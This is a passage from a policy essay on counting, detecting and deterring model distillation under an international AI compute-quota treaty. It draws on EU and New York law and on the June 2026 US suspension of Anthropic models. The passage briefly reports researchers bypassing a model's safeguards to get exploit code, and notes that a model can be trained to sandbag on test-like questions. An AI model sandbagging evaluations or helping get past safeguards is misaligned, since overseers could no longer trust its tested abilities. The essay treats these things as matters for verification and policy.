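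A complete ban on distillation would avoid the need to calculate how much distilled training counts against the quota. It fits the companies' existing terms for developers of competing models, but it would prohibit much more than those terms do. Public web pages already contain a great deal of AI-written text, so a strict ban would make most new base models illegal. It would also prohibit a bank from training a small model on a large one's answers to save money. The drafters would have to decide whether the ban covers a teacher model's grades as well as its answers. If it doesn't, developers could still use the teacher to score a student's attempts, which worked better than imitation in the recent experiments on mathematics.

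### How the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties to test the model, secure it and report incidents. The Act's recitals count synthetic data generation toward that total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* explained how to calculate the total in July 2025.

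Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers should count the compute used to generate any training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. For example, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". The EU has therefore adopted the second rule and rejected the third.

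Counting discarded data could change the result for the student in the example. If its developer had collected two and a half times as many answers as it used, the total would reach 10^22. But a developer near the limit would stop discarding answers, and would lose little by doing so, since filtering made no significant difference in the *OpenThoughts* experiments.

The guidelines do not distinguish between answers from a developer's own model and answers the developer bought. They allow any estimation method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, and they describe two. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The other multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens, times 6. An inspector could compare the two estimates to check the student's compute. Neither method works for a teacher behind an API,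 because the customer doesn't know what chips it runs on or how many weights it has.

A treaty that copied these rules would also exempt the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The exemption has a reasonable basis, since it may be impossible to tell such data from the rest of the web. But under a quota deal, a university in the recipient state could publish a large collection of the teacher model's answers, and every developer in the country could then train on them without counting the compute used to generate them against the quota.

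The Act's thresholds are too high to cover most distillation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training DeepSeek-R1 on 100 billion tokens of a better model's answers would use about half a percent of that compute, or one and a half percent counting the compute used to generate the answers. The total, including the original training, would still be less than half the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

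The guidelines are not legally binding, and there is also pressure to raise the 10^25 figure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature wrote distillation into law, then removed it before the law took effect. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 and defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model also qualified if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

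Unlike all four counting rules, that clause added nothing to the student's total and instead gave distilled models their own, lower threshold. At $5 million, the threshold was still very high. At an assumed $3 per hour for an H100, the example's training run costs about $8,000, while $5 million would buy about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, more than twice what the draft treaty would allow for any training run. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final run would only just have exceeded the threshold.

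The definition also had gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Reinforcement learning on the teacher's grades is not supervised learning in the usual sense. The definition would also have excluded a student as large as its teacher, or one that matched the teacher only at programming. The teacher itself had to meet the 10^26 test, so a model distilled from a distilled model was not covered either.

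New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment followed California's definition of a frontier model and removed the cost threshold and the distillation clause.

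The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the 2025 article and keeps only the threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The bill has no provision for counting the teacher's inference or training, so New York now follows the first rule, with the base model's training included. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use other developers' models, including through APIs, are not frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* as of 10 November 2026.

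Both laws impose duties on developers of the largest models and were not meant to hold a state to a quota, but they are still useful to treaty drafters. New York's practice of adding up successive changes to one model would stop a developer from splitting a long run into short ones. The draft treaty's definition of a training run leaves open whether successive runs count together. If they did, the student model in the example could go through two such runs, and a third would take it over 10^22.

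A subtler way of splitting is to train several copies of a model on different parts of the data and then average their weights. The European guidelines add together the compute used to produce all the weights that go into the merged model.

### What inspectors would see above the line

For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty would give inspectors almost everything they need to recognise distillation. Before a run, the developer must hand over all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Staff of the treaty's technical body examine the data under supervision, on site or through a secure system, and a log records what they open. They can refuse the run if the access is insufficient. Inspectors from the United States and China must then be present at the facility and approve the run in writing.

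A developer would find it hard to disguise a folder of 800,000 worked solutions. It could have another model reword them and claim that its staff wrote them, but it would then have to give a credible account of who wrote billions of tokens of mathematics. Inspection also creates a problem in a quota deal, because training data may include patient records or government files, which an inspector from the provider state would be able to read. The draft tries to reduce this risk by forbidding inspectors to take away data or storage devices.

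Inspectors also compare the code with a list of approved techniques. Scher and colleagues included this list mainly to stop new and more efficient methods from getting around the limits. Their definition of the relevant methods covers data generation as well as training algorithms, so the list could also regulate distillation. The parties could leave distillation off the list, or approve it only for certain teachers or subjects. This would be more flexible than any counting rule, because the technical body can propose changes to the list without renegotiating the treaty. However, inspectors often couldn't identify distillation from the code alone, because the same program can fine-tune a model on a teacher's answers or on a textbook.

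The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can order a pause in the run if it finds worrying abilities. With the weights, it could run the watermark and fingerprint tests under the best conditions. Ordinary ability tests would be weaker evidence, because a small model that performs far better than its compute would suggest may have learned from a better model, or its developer may have found a better training method.

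### Telling training from inference

Most of the chips in a recipient state with a generous chip quota would be serving models, not training them. The draft's monitoring of chip use begins by separating training from inference. Training differs physically in that it changes the weights, needs several times as much memory, and makes the chips in a large run exchange corrections constantly. Inspectors could record a checksum of the weights a facility was meant to be serving, rerun a random sample of logged requests, and check whether the answers matched and whether the logged work accounted for the chips' time.

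That works for large runs, but a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak could complete the example's training run in about a minute and a half. If inspectors failed to account for 0.1% of its operations, they would miss almost one such run a day. The 30% margin in the European guidelines would be too wide to detect such runs.

Even perfect monitoring of chips would show only that someone had trained a model. A hospital adapting a model to its own records and a developer distilling a frontier model produce the same pattern of chip activity. They differ in their training data, which that activity does not reveal. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to identify, because the student model spends much of the run generating attempts, which is inference.

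The equipment for remote monitoring does not exist yet either. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms secure against capable states that would cheat secretly but fear being caught. They add that less secure versions might be ready in months, and that refitting existing chips might take one or two years.

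### Where small runs fall through

The student model in the example would fall outside all of these measures. Its training uses less than 10^22 FLOP, so nobody has to report it, and no inspector sees the code or the data. The list of approved techniques applies only above that threshold. The run also fits on the 16 H100s that may stay undeclared. The developer can download the base model and collect the answers through access that the provider promised.

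It is also not limited to one run. A single cluster of that size, running at 40% of peak, could complete more than 50 runs in a year. Adding up the runs on each model would help, but distillation suits specialisation, so a developer could train a separate student for each skill, such as programming or biology, and never merge them.

Finding the clusters would be hard. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 600 times the size of the cluster in question. For anything smaller, they rely on the state's own authorities, who can use sales records, reporting duties and interviews with technicians. Those authorities may be willing to pursue a company that cheats, but their help is useless if the government is behind the project.

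None of this is a mistake in the draft, which aims to prevent superintelligence. It sets the threshold at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. The second reason applies only to models trained from scratch, because a student built on R1 with 10^22 FLOP of distillation is far more capable than a model trained with 10^22 FLOP in total.

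### Lowering the line

The obvious repair is a lower threshold. How low it has to go depends on which runs the parties want to catch:

| Monitoring line | Smallest known or estimated run above it | Time to reach the line on 16 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 37 billion active weights, 100 billion tokens | 18 days |
| 3 × 10^21 | The example's student | 5 days |
| 1.5 × 10^21 | DeepSeek's own 32-billion-weight student | 3 days |
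| 5 × 10^19 | The Shanghai team's student of o1 | 2 hours |

The draft's reasoning supports the first reduction in the threshold. The draft cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, so a threshold that tracked ability would fall from 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^21 after one year, just below the compute used in the example's training run.

A hospital group that fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of its own notes would use 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, almost four times the threshold in the last row. Under the draft's procedure, inspectors from two countries would have to visit the hospital to approve a job that takes a few hours. One H100 could reach the threshold in a day and a half, so the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall to a single chip, which costs around $30,000. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring would eventually have to extend to consumer computers if methods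 kept improving, and call that undesirable whether or not it would work. Setting a threshold low enough to catch small distillation runs would make such monitoring necessary sooner.

A better-targeted version could draw on New York's abandoned clause. The agreement could keep the 10^22 threshold for training in general and set a lower one, say 10^20, for any run that uses the provider's answers. The developer would notify the technical body and start without waiting for approval. The hospital that trains on its own notes would have nothing to file. A cheating developer would not file either, but it would then have broken a definite rule.

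### Limiting capability instead

A limit on what a model can do would make the counting rules unnecessary, because a student model that reached a forbidden level would be in breach however little compute its training used. Under a similar EU rule, the European Commission can already classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the classification triggers the obligations.

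Scher and colleagues rejected capability limits because a new model's abilities are hard to predict, but that objection is weaker for distillation than for frontier training. The teacher already exists, anyone can test it, and its abilities largely limit those of a student that only imitates it. Inspectors could therefore make a reasonable guess at how capable the student could become before the run begins. The guess would fail if the developer then trained the student with reinforcement learning for a long time, but such a run would be more likely to exceed a compute limit.

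The other difficulties are worse. Someone has to choose the tests, and every choice favours one side. The R1 student scored within 7 points of its teacher on one mathematics test and 36 points below it on a test of following instructions, so whether it "matched" R1 depends on the test. A developer can also train a model to do badly on questions that look like a test. Testers who have the weights and can fine-tune the model have a better chance of finding the hidden ability than testers who can only send it questions. A government that keeps a model secret will not submit it for testing.

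A capability limit would also change what the recipient had agreed to, which was to use less compute and, presumably, to make the most of it. If its engineers found a way to get frontier performance from a small training run, a capability limit would take away a benefit that a compute quota would let the country keep. The recipient would probably accept limits in a few dangerous fields, such as biological weapons, more readily than a cap on general ability. In those fields, a provider state could also least tolerate even a copy that arrives a year late.

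### Declaring the training data

Distillation differs from other fine-tuning in the source of its data, so the most direct approach is to make developers declare that source. EU law already requires some of this. Developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content, for which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the format. They also have to keep technical documentation on the training process, data and compute, which the EU's AI Office can request. A developer who modifies an existing model enough to take on these obligations has to document only the changes and the new training data. A quota agreement could use that last duty almost unchanged, provided it applied to runs far below the EU's threshold of a third of the original model's training compute.

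A declaration would have to list the new data used to train each fine-tuned model, any outside model that wrote or graded that data, and the accounts that collected it. The provider could then compare the declared accounts with its own billing records. A customer that had bought 80 billion tokens and declared 1 billion for training would have to explain the difference, which might well be innocent.

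Inspectors could check some declarations by repeating part of the training. They would take a saved copy of the half-trained student, continue training it on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. For the example's run, repeating 1% of the training would take 16 H100s less than two hours. The match would not be exact, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. A developer would find it difficult to invent false data that led to the same weights.

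The provider could also search the declared data for its own answers. If it deletes customers' text for privacy, it could keep checksums of the answers and search for matches. Rewording the answers would defeat this check, and none of the methods described here would catch a model that its developer never declares.

Even then, declarations have one advantage over thresholds, because they give whistleblowers a violation to report. A secret distillation project needs people to collect the answers, clean them and run the training, and the draft treaty protects and rewards whistleblowers. With a declaration rule, those people would know that their employer was breaking the agreement and could point to the missing or false document. Under a threshold of 10^22 FLOP alone, the same project would be legal.

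## Whether a state would take the offer and keep to its terms

A state that hides a distillation project risks losing the access it gave up computing power to obtain. How much that risk deters it depends on what a domestic model is worth to the state, how likely the provider is to find out, and how much losing the service would hurt the country.

### When distilling pays

If the government simply weighs expected gains against expected losses, it will distil when

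```
V > C + p × L
```

V is the value of a domestic model to a state that already has access to the provider's models. C is the cost of making it, p is the chance that the provider detects the project and ends access, and L is the loss if it does. V comes mainly from work that the provider's rules forbid or that the state would not send to a foreign company, such as military planning.

In an example with invented numbers, the agreement has five years left. Access is worth $20 billion a year more to the country than the models it could otherwise use, or $100 billion in total. A domestic model is worth another $25 billion and costs $1 billion to make, so the net gain is $24 billion. Distilling pays if p is below 24%. The cost hardly affects the result, and $1 billion is a high estimate, since the teacher's answers might cost a few million dollars.

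The inequality treats the state as a single decision-maker, but a developer would gain the student model while hospitals and banks would lose the service. A company may therefore find distillation worth the risk even when that risk is far too high for its country. Even a government that intended to keep the terms would have to police its own developers.

### How the threat of a cut-off weakens

The example so far assumes that the student is useless once access ends. But the student stays on the recipient's computers and can take over part of the work, which makes the cut-off less painful. The table keeps the other invented numbers and varies only how well the student replaces the service and how long the agreement has left:

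| Share of the service the student replaces | Years left | Loss from a cut-off | Chance of a cut-off needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $100 billion | 24% |
| 60% for one year, then none | 5 | $88 billion | 27% |
| 60% at first, falling by 15 points a year | 5 | $70 billion | 34% |
| 60% throughout | 5 | $40 billion | 60% |
| 60% at first, falling by 15 points a year | 2 | $19 billion | Even certainty is not enough |

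The threat of losing access fails completely near the end of the agreement, because the recipient would soon lose access anyway, while its domestic model would keep its value.

How quickly a distilled model becomes outdated depends partly on how soon the provider releases a newer one. Anthropic released its restricted model Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Even a perfect copy of Mythos 5 would have been out of date in twelve weeks.

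The recipient's alternatives also matter. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January that China was roughly six months behind the American frontier, close to the seven-month average on Epoch AI's index. With that lag, a Chinese copy of a frontier model would be ahead of other Chinese models for about half a year. A compute quota would slow the development of those other models, so the copy would stay ahead longer.

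Some work also doesn't require newer models. A student model that drafts good hospital letters this year will draft equally good ones next year, whereas a model that defends computer networks has to keep up with the attackers' models. The recipient can also keep improving its student model through reinforcement learning, as far as its compute quota allows.

If the agreement also stopped the provider from developing stronger models, the distilled model would hardly become outdated. The recipient could distil once and then have little need of the provider. Access is therefore a poor incentive in a treaty meant to halt AI development, and a better one where the provider keeps releasing stronger models.

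### Whether the provider would carry out the threat

A provider may detect a project and still not punish it. If it detects half of all projects and cuts off access in half of those cases, the chance that a project leads to a cutoff (p) is only 25%.

The provider has good reasons not to respond to a breach by ending access. Its companies would lose a large customer, and the evidence might be a pattern of requests that the recipient could dispute. More importantly, the recipient accepted the smaller quota in return for access, so if access ended, it would probably consider itself free to exceed the quota by buying or building more chips.

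Smaller penalties are easier to carry out. The provider could suspend the company responsible, or delay the country's access to the newest model by six months. The agreement could also require the recipient to place a deposit with a third party and forfeit it for cheating, a loss that a student model can't replace. In the example with a gradually ageing student, a $15 billion deposit lowers the chance needed to deter cheating from 34% to 28%. With only two years left, a 71% chance is enough with the deposit, but even certainty would not be enough without it.

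### The withdrawal of June 2026

A recipient that keeps its promises also has to consider that the provider may end access for reasons unrelated to distillation, as the United States did to its allies in June 2026.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and on its own staff. The department's letter cited national security but did not explain the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply.

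Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the exploit. The White House may also have acted because it suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos 5. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) attributes the account of that suspicion to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to the news site Semafor.

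The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

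Washington gave allies no special treatment. The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it days after Anthropic agreed, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported during that week's G7 summit in France. President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy American companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against overreliance on particular models, saying "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

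At the summit the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, objects that Washington could then grant or remove access at will. The proposal would also do nothing for China, the state that matters most in a quota deal. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* describes the proposal's purpose as helping G7 countries defend themselves against rivals such as China.

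A smaller withdrawal followed in September, when the White House told American companies to stop sharing their latest models with the British officials who test them for safety. It reversed that decision by 11 October after lobbying by a British minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

None of these allies had a treaty right to the models, whereas a quota agreement would presumably create one. But governments commonly reserve the right to set an agreement aside for national security, the reason the United States gave in June. A rival state would have little reason to expect better treatment than Britain received.

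Cutting off access would also be easier under a quota deal than it was in June. The provider's companies would have contracts with organisations in the recipient state, and could block those organisations' accounts without checking anyone's nationality or disrupting service at home. This makes the threat of punishment for distillation more credible, but it also makes it easier to withdraw access arbitrarily.

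### Why an honest recipient may want its own model

Suppose the recipient in the example sees a 20% chance that the provider will withdraw access at the outset for its own reasons. The gradually ageing student would replace $30 billion worth of the lost service, so it is worth another $6 billion as insurance, which raises the net gain from distilling to $30 billion. The recipient also risks less by distilling, because it might lose access anyway, so the expected loss from a punitive cut-off falls from $70 billion to $56 billion. Together, these changes raise the chance of a cut-off needed to deter distillation from 34% to 54%.

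The risk of withdrawal also affects whether the state signs. If the computing power it gives up is worth $90 billion, a state that planned to use the service honestly would expect to lose by signing, because a 20% risk of withdrawal reduces the expected value of access to $80 billion. A state that distils and faces a 30% chance of punishment can expect about $93 billion, so only a state that intended to cheat would accept these terms.

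Dennis and colleagues argue that a country that plans around promised benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the provider reneges. The provider could let a country come to rely on its models for economic growth and public services, then threaten to revoke access unless the country adopts certain policies. It could also restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. A quota deal between the United States and China could look to Beijing much like this second tactic, because American companies already withhold their models from China.

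They also list restrictions on developing competing models among the conditions that could undermine a country's ability to build its own technology. A ban on distillation is such a restriction. It may be necessary for the quota to be effective, but the recipient will see that it also keeps the country dependent on the provider. Dennis and colleagues draw a comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions for the sake of global security. The resulting inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons has become more contentious over time.

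Governments were already trying to reduce their dependence on foreign technology before the June cut-off. The EU had announced a plan to do so earlier that month, and national or regional language models existed in Latin America, South-East Asia and the Middle East. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the cut-off strengthened the case for such projects and for open-weight models. Singapore's national programme, for instance, builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

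Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% among its top models in 2026. This growth shows that many customers would have alternatives to American models, but it does not measure distrust of American suppliers, because price explains at least part of it. Customers have fewer alternatives for the most demanding work. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make Washington reconsider.

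Guarantees of access could reduce a state's need to insure itself against losing it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the United States tell its allies what determines the level of capability they receive, when it may restrict access, and what protects them against abrupt withdrawal. In return, the allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology to others.

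A quota deal could place a copy of an agreed model's weights with a neutral body, which would release them to the recipient if the provider withdrew access without cause. The recipient would then have a backup without distilling one. But someone would have to judge quickly what counts as cause, and the neutral body would become a target for theft. The agreement could also raise the recipient's quota automatically after a wrongful withdrawal. That remedy would be fair but slow, because new data centres take years to build.

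### Six versions of the offer

The terms of access affect both sides of the inequality. A more useful service gives the recipient more to lose, but it usually also exposes more for a student to learn:

| Offer | Value to the recipient | Distillation risk | What the recipient keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished applications only | Low for a country with its own software industry | Lowest, though narrow skills still leak | Little beyond saved output |
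| Monitored API to the newest models | High | High | Saved answers and any students |
| API to older models | Depends on the delay | Limited mainly to the older model's abilities | The same, at a lower level |
| Newest model hosted in the recipient state under joint control | Very high | High, plus the risk of stolen weights | Possibly the model itself |
| Licence to distil up to an agreed size | Moderate alone, high with an API | The provider accepts a known amount | The licensed student |
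| Released weights | Highest at first | The recipient has no need to distil that model | Everything |

Offering older models seems a natural compromise, but the delay is hard to set. If Chinese models trail the frontier by about seven months, access to an American model a year old would be worth little to China. A delay of three months would preserve most of the service's value but also most of the distillation risk. Access to older models would be worth more if the quota held back the recipient's own models, because even an old American model would eventually be better than anything the recipient could train.

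Joint hosting resembles Belfield's licensed national bodies, except that both states would have to approve changes to the model. The two states could also agree to keep request logs inside the country, which would ease the worry that foreign companies could read a ministry's requests.

But the provider would have to protect the weights in a building that the other state could seize. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, said in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If the companies can't protect the weights at home, hosting them in a rival state is far riskier.

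Released weights leave the provider with nothing to cut off, though their value fades unless it keeps releasing newer models.

Belfield suggests instead offering access to advanced chips to states that accept international safeguards. Chips keep working if relations worsen, so they are a more dependable reward than API access, but supplying them would undo part of the quota.

### Licences to distil

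Some commercial terms already permit distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and stated that users may distil it into other models. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 let developers use the model's output to improve other models if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Both models were open-weight, so their makers had already given up control of the models being distilled.

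Companies with closed models have offered something narrower. In October 2024, OpenAI introduced a service that let customers fine-tune its smaller models on the answers of its larger ones. Amazon announced a similar service that year for several companies' models. In both services, the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's computers, so a hospital can get a cheaper model for its own task but can't take the weights elsewhere. A licence on these terms would not protect a recipient state against losing access, since the provider could switch off both models.

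A licence in a quota deal would therefore have to let the recipient keep the student. The simplest arrangement would be for the provider to train the student itself. It could use the teacher's full probabilities, leave out dangerous subjects and deliver a new student every year. The recipient would run the weights on its own chips, and its developers would not need to collect the teacher's answers to train a student.

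The licence would reduce what a state gains by cheating. If the licensed student model provided $15 billion of the $25 billion that a domestic model is worth, a secret project would add only $10 billion and cost $1 billion. If the state kept the same gradually ageing backup after a cut-off, the chance of a cut-off needed to deter cheating would fall from 34% to 13%. A penalty too weak to stop unlicensed distillation might then be strong enough. However, the licence would guarantee the recipient a model that it might otherwise have failed to get.

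A size limit would not hold the student's ability constant, because training methods keep improving. QwQ-32B, with 32 billion weights, matched the much larger R1 on most of the tests Alibaba ran. The states would therefore need to review the limit regularly. They would also need a rule on further training, because the recipient could use the licensed student as the base for reinforcement learning or for more distillation from the API.

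### Is some distillation an acceptable price?

The case for accepting the distillation risk is that Chinese developers already obtain American models' answers, and China has promised no compute quota in return. If just as much leaked under an agreement that also capped China's chips, the provider would be better off. The cap would still limit large-scale training, and a state that distilled a model and then left the agreement would start with few chips.

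On this view, the provider should concentrate on stopping large training runs and tolerate student models that stay behind the frontier. The argument is strongest when the quota is meant to prevent any state from training models beyond an agreed level, because a student that imitates an existing teacher does not by itself advance the frontier.

The opposing argument is that a deal would make the leak worse. Lawful access would make answers easier to collect, and the provider would have to relax some of the safeguards that may have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot in autumn 2026. The quota would also give developers more reason to distil. If the provider made the deal to preserve a lead of six or seven months, a student model that closed half of that gap would cancel much of the benefit.

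The provider has to keep releasing stronger models so that access stays attractive and models distilled from earlier ones fall out of date. A providing state that wanted the agreement in order to slow AI down would therefore have to keep advancing its own AI to secure the recipient's restraint.

The argument for tolerance fails for abilities that could cause mass harm, because one competent copy may be enough to cause it, whatever the size of the recipient's quota. The provider could leave those abilities out of the offer and share the rest. Dennis and colleagues think this separation is possible but hard to carry out, and they expect it to reduce the offer's value to the recipient. Programming is the hardest case, because a model that can find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can also find them for an attacker.
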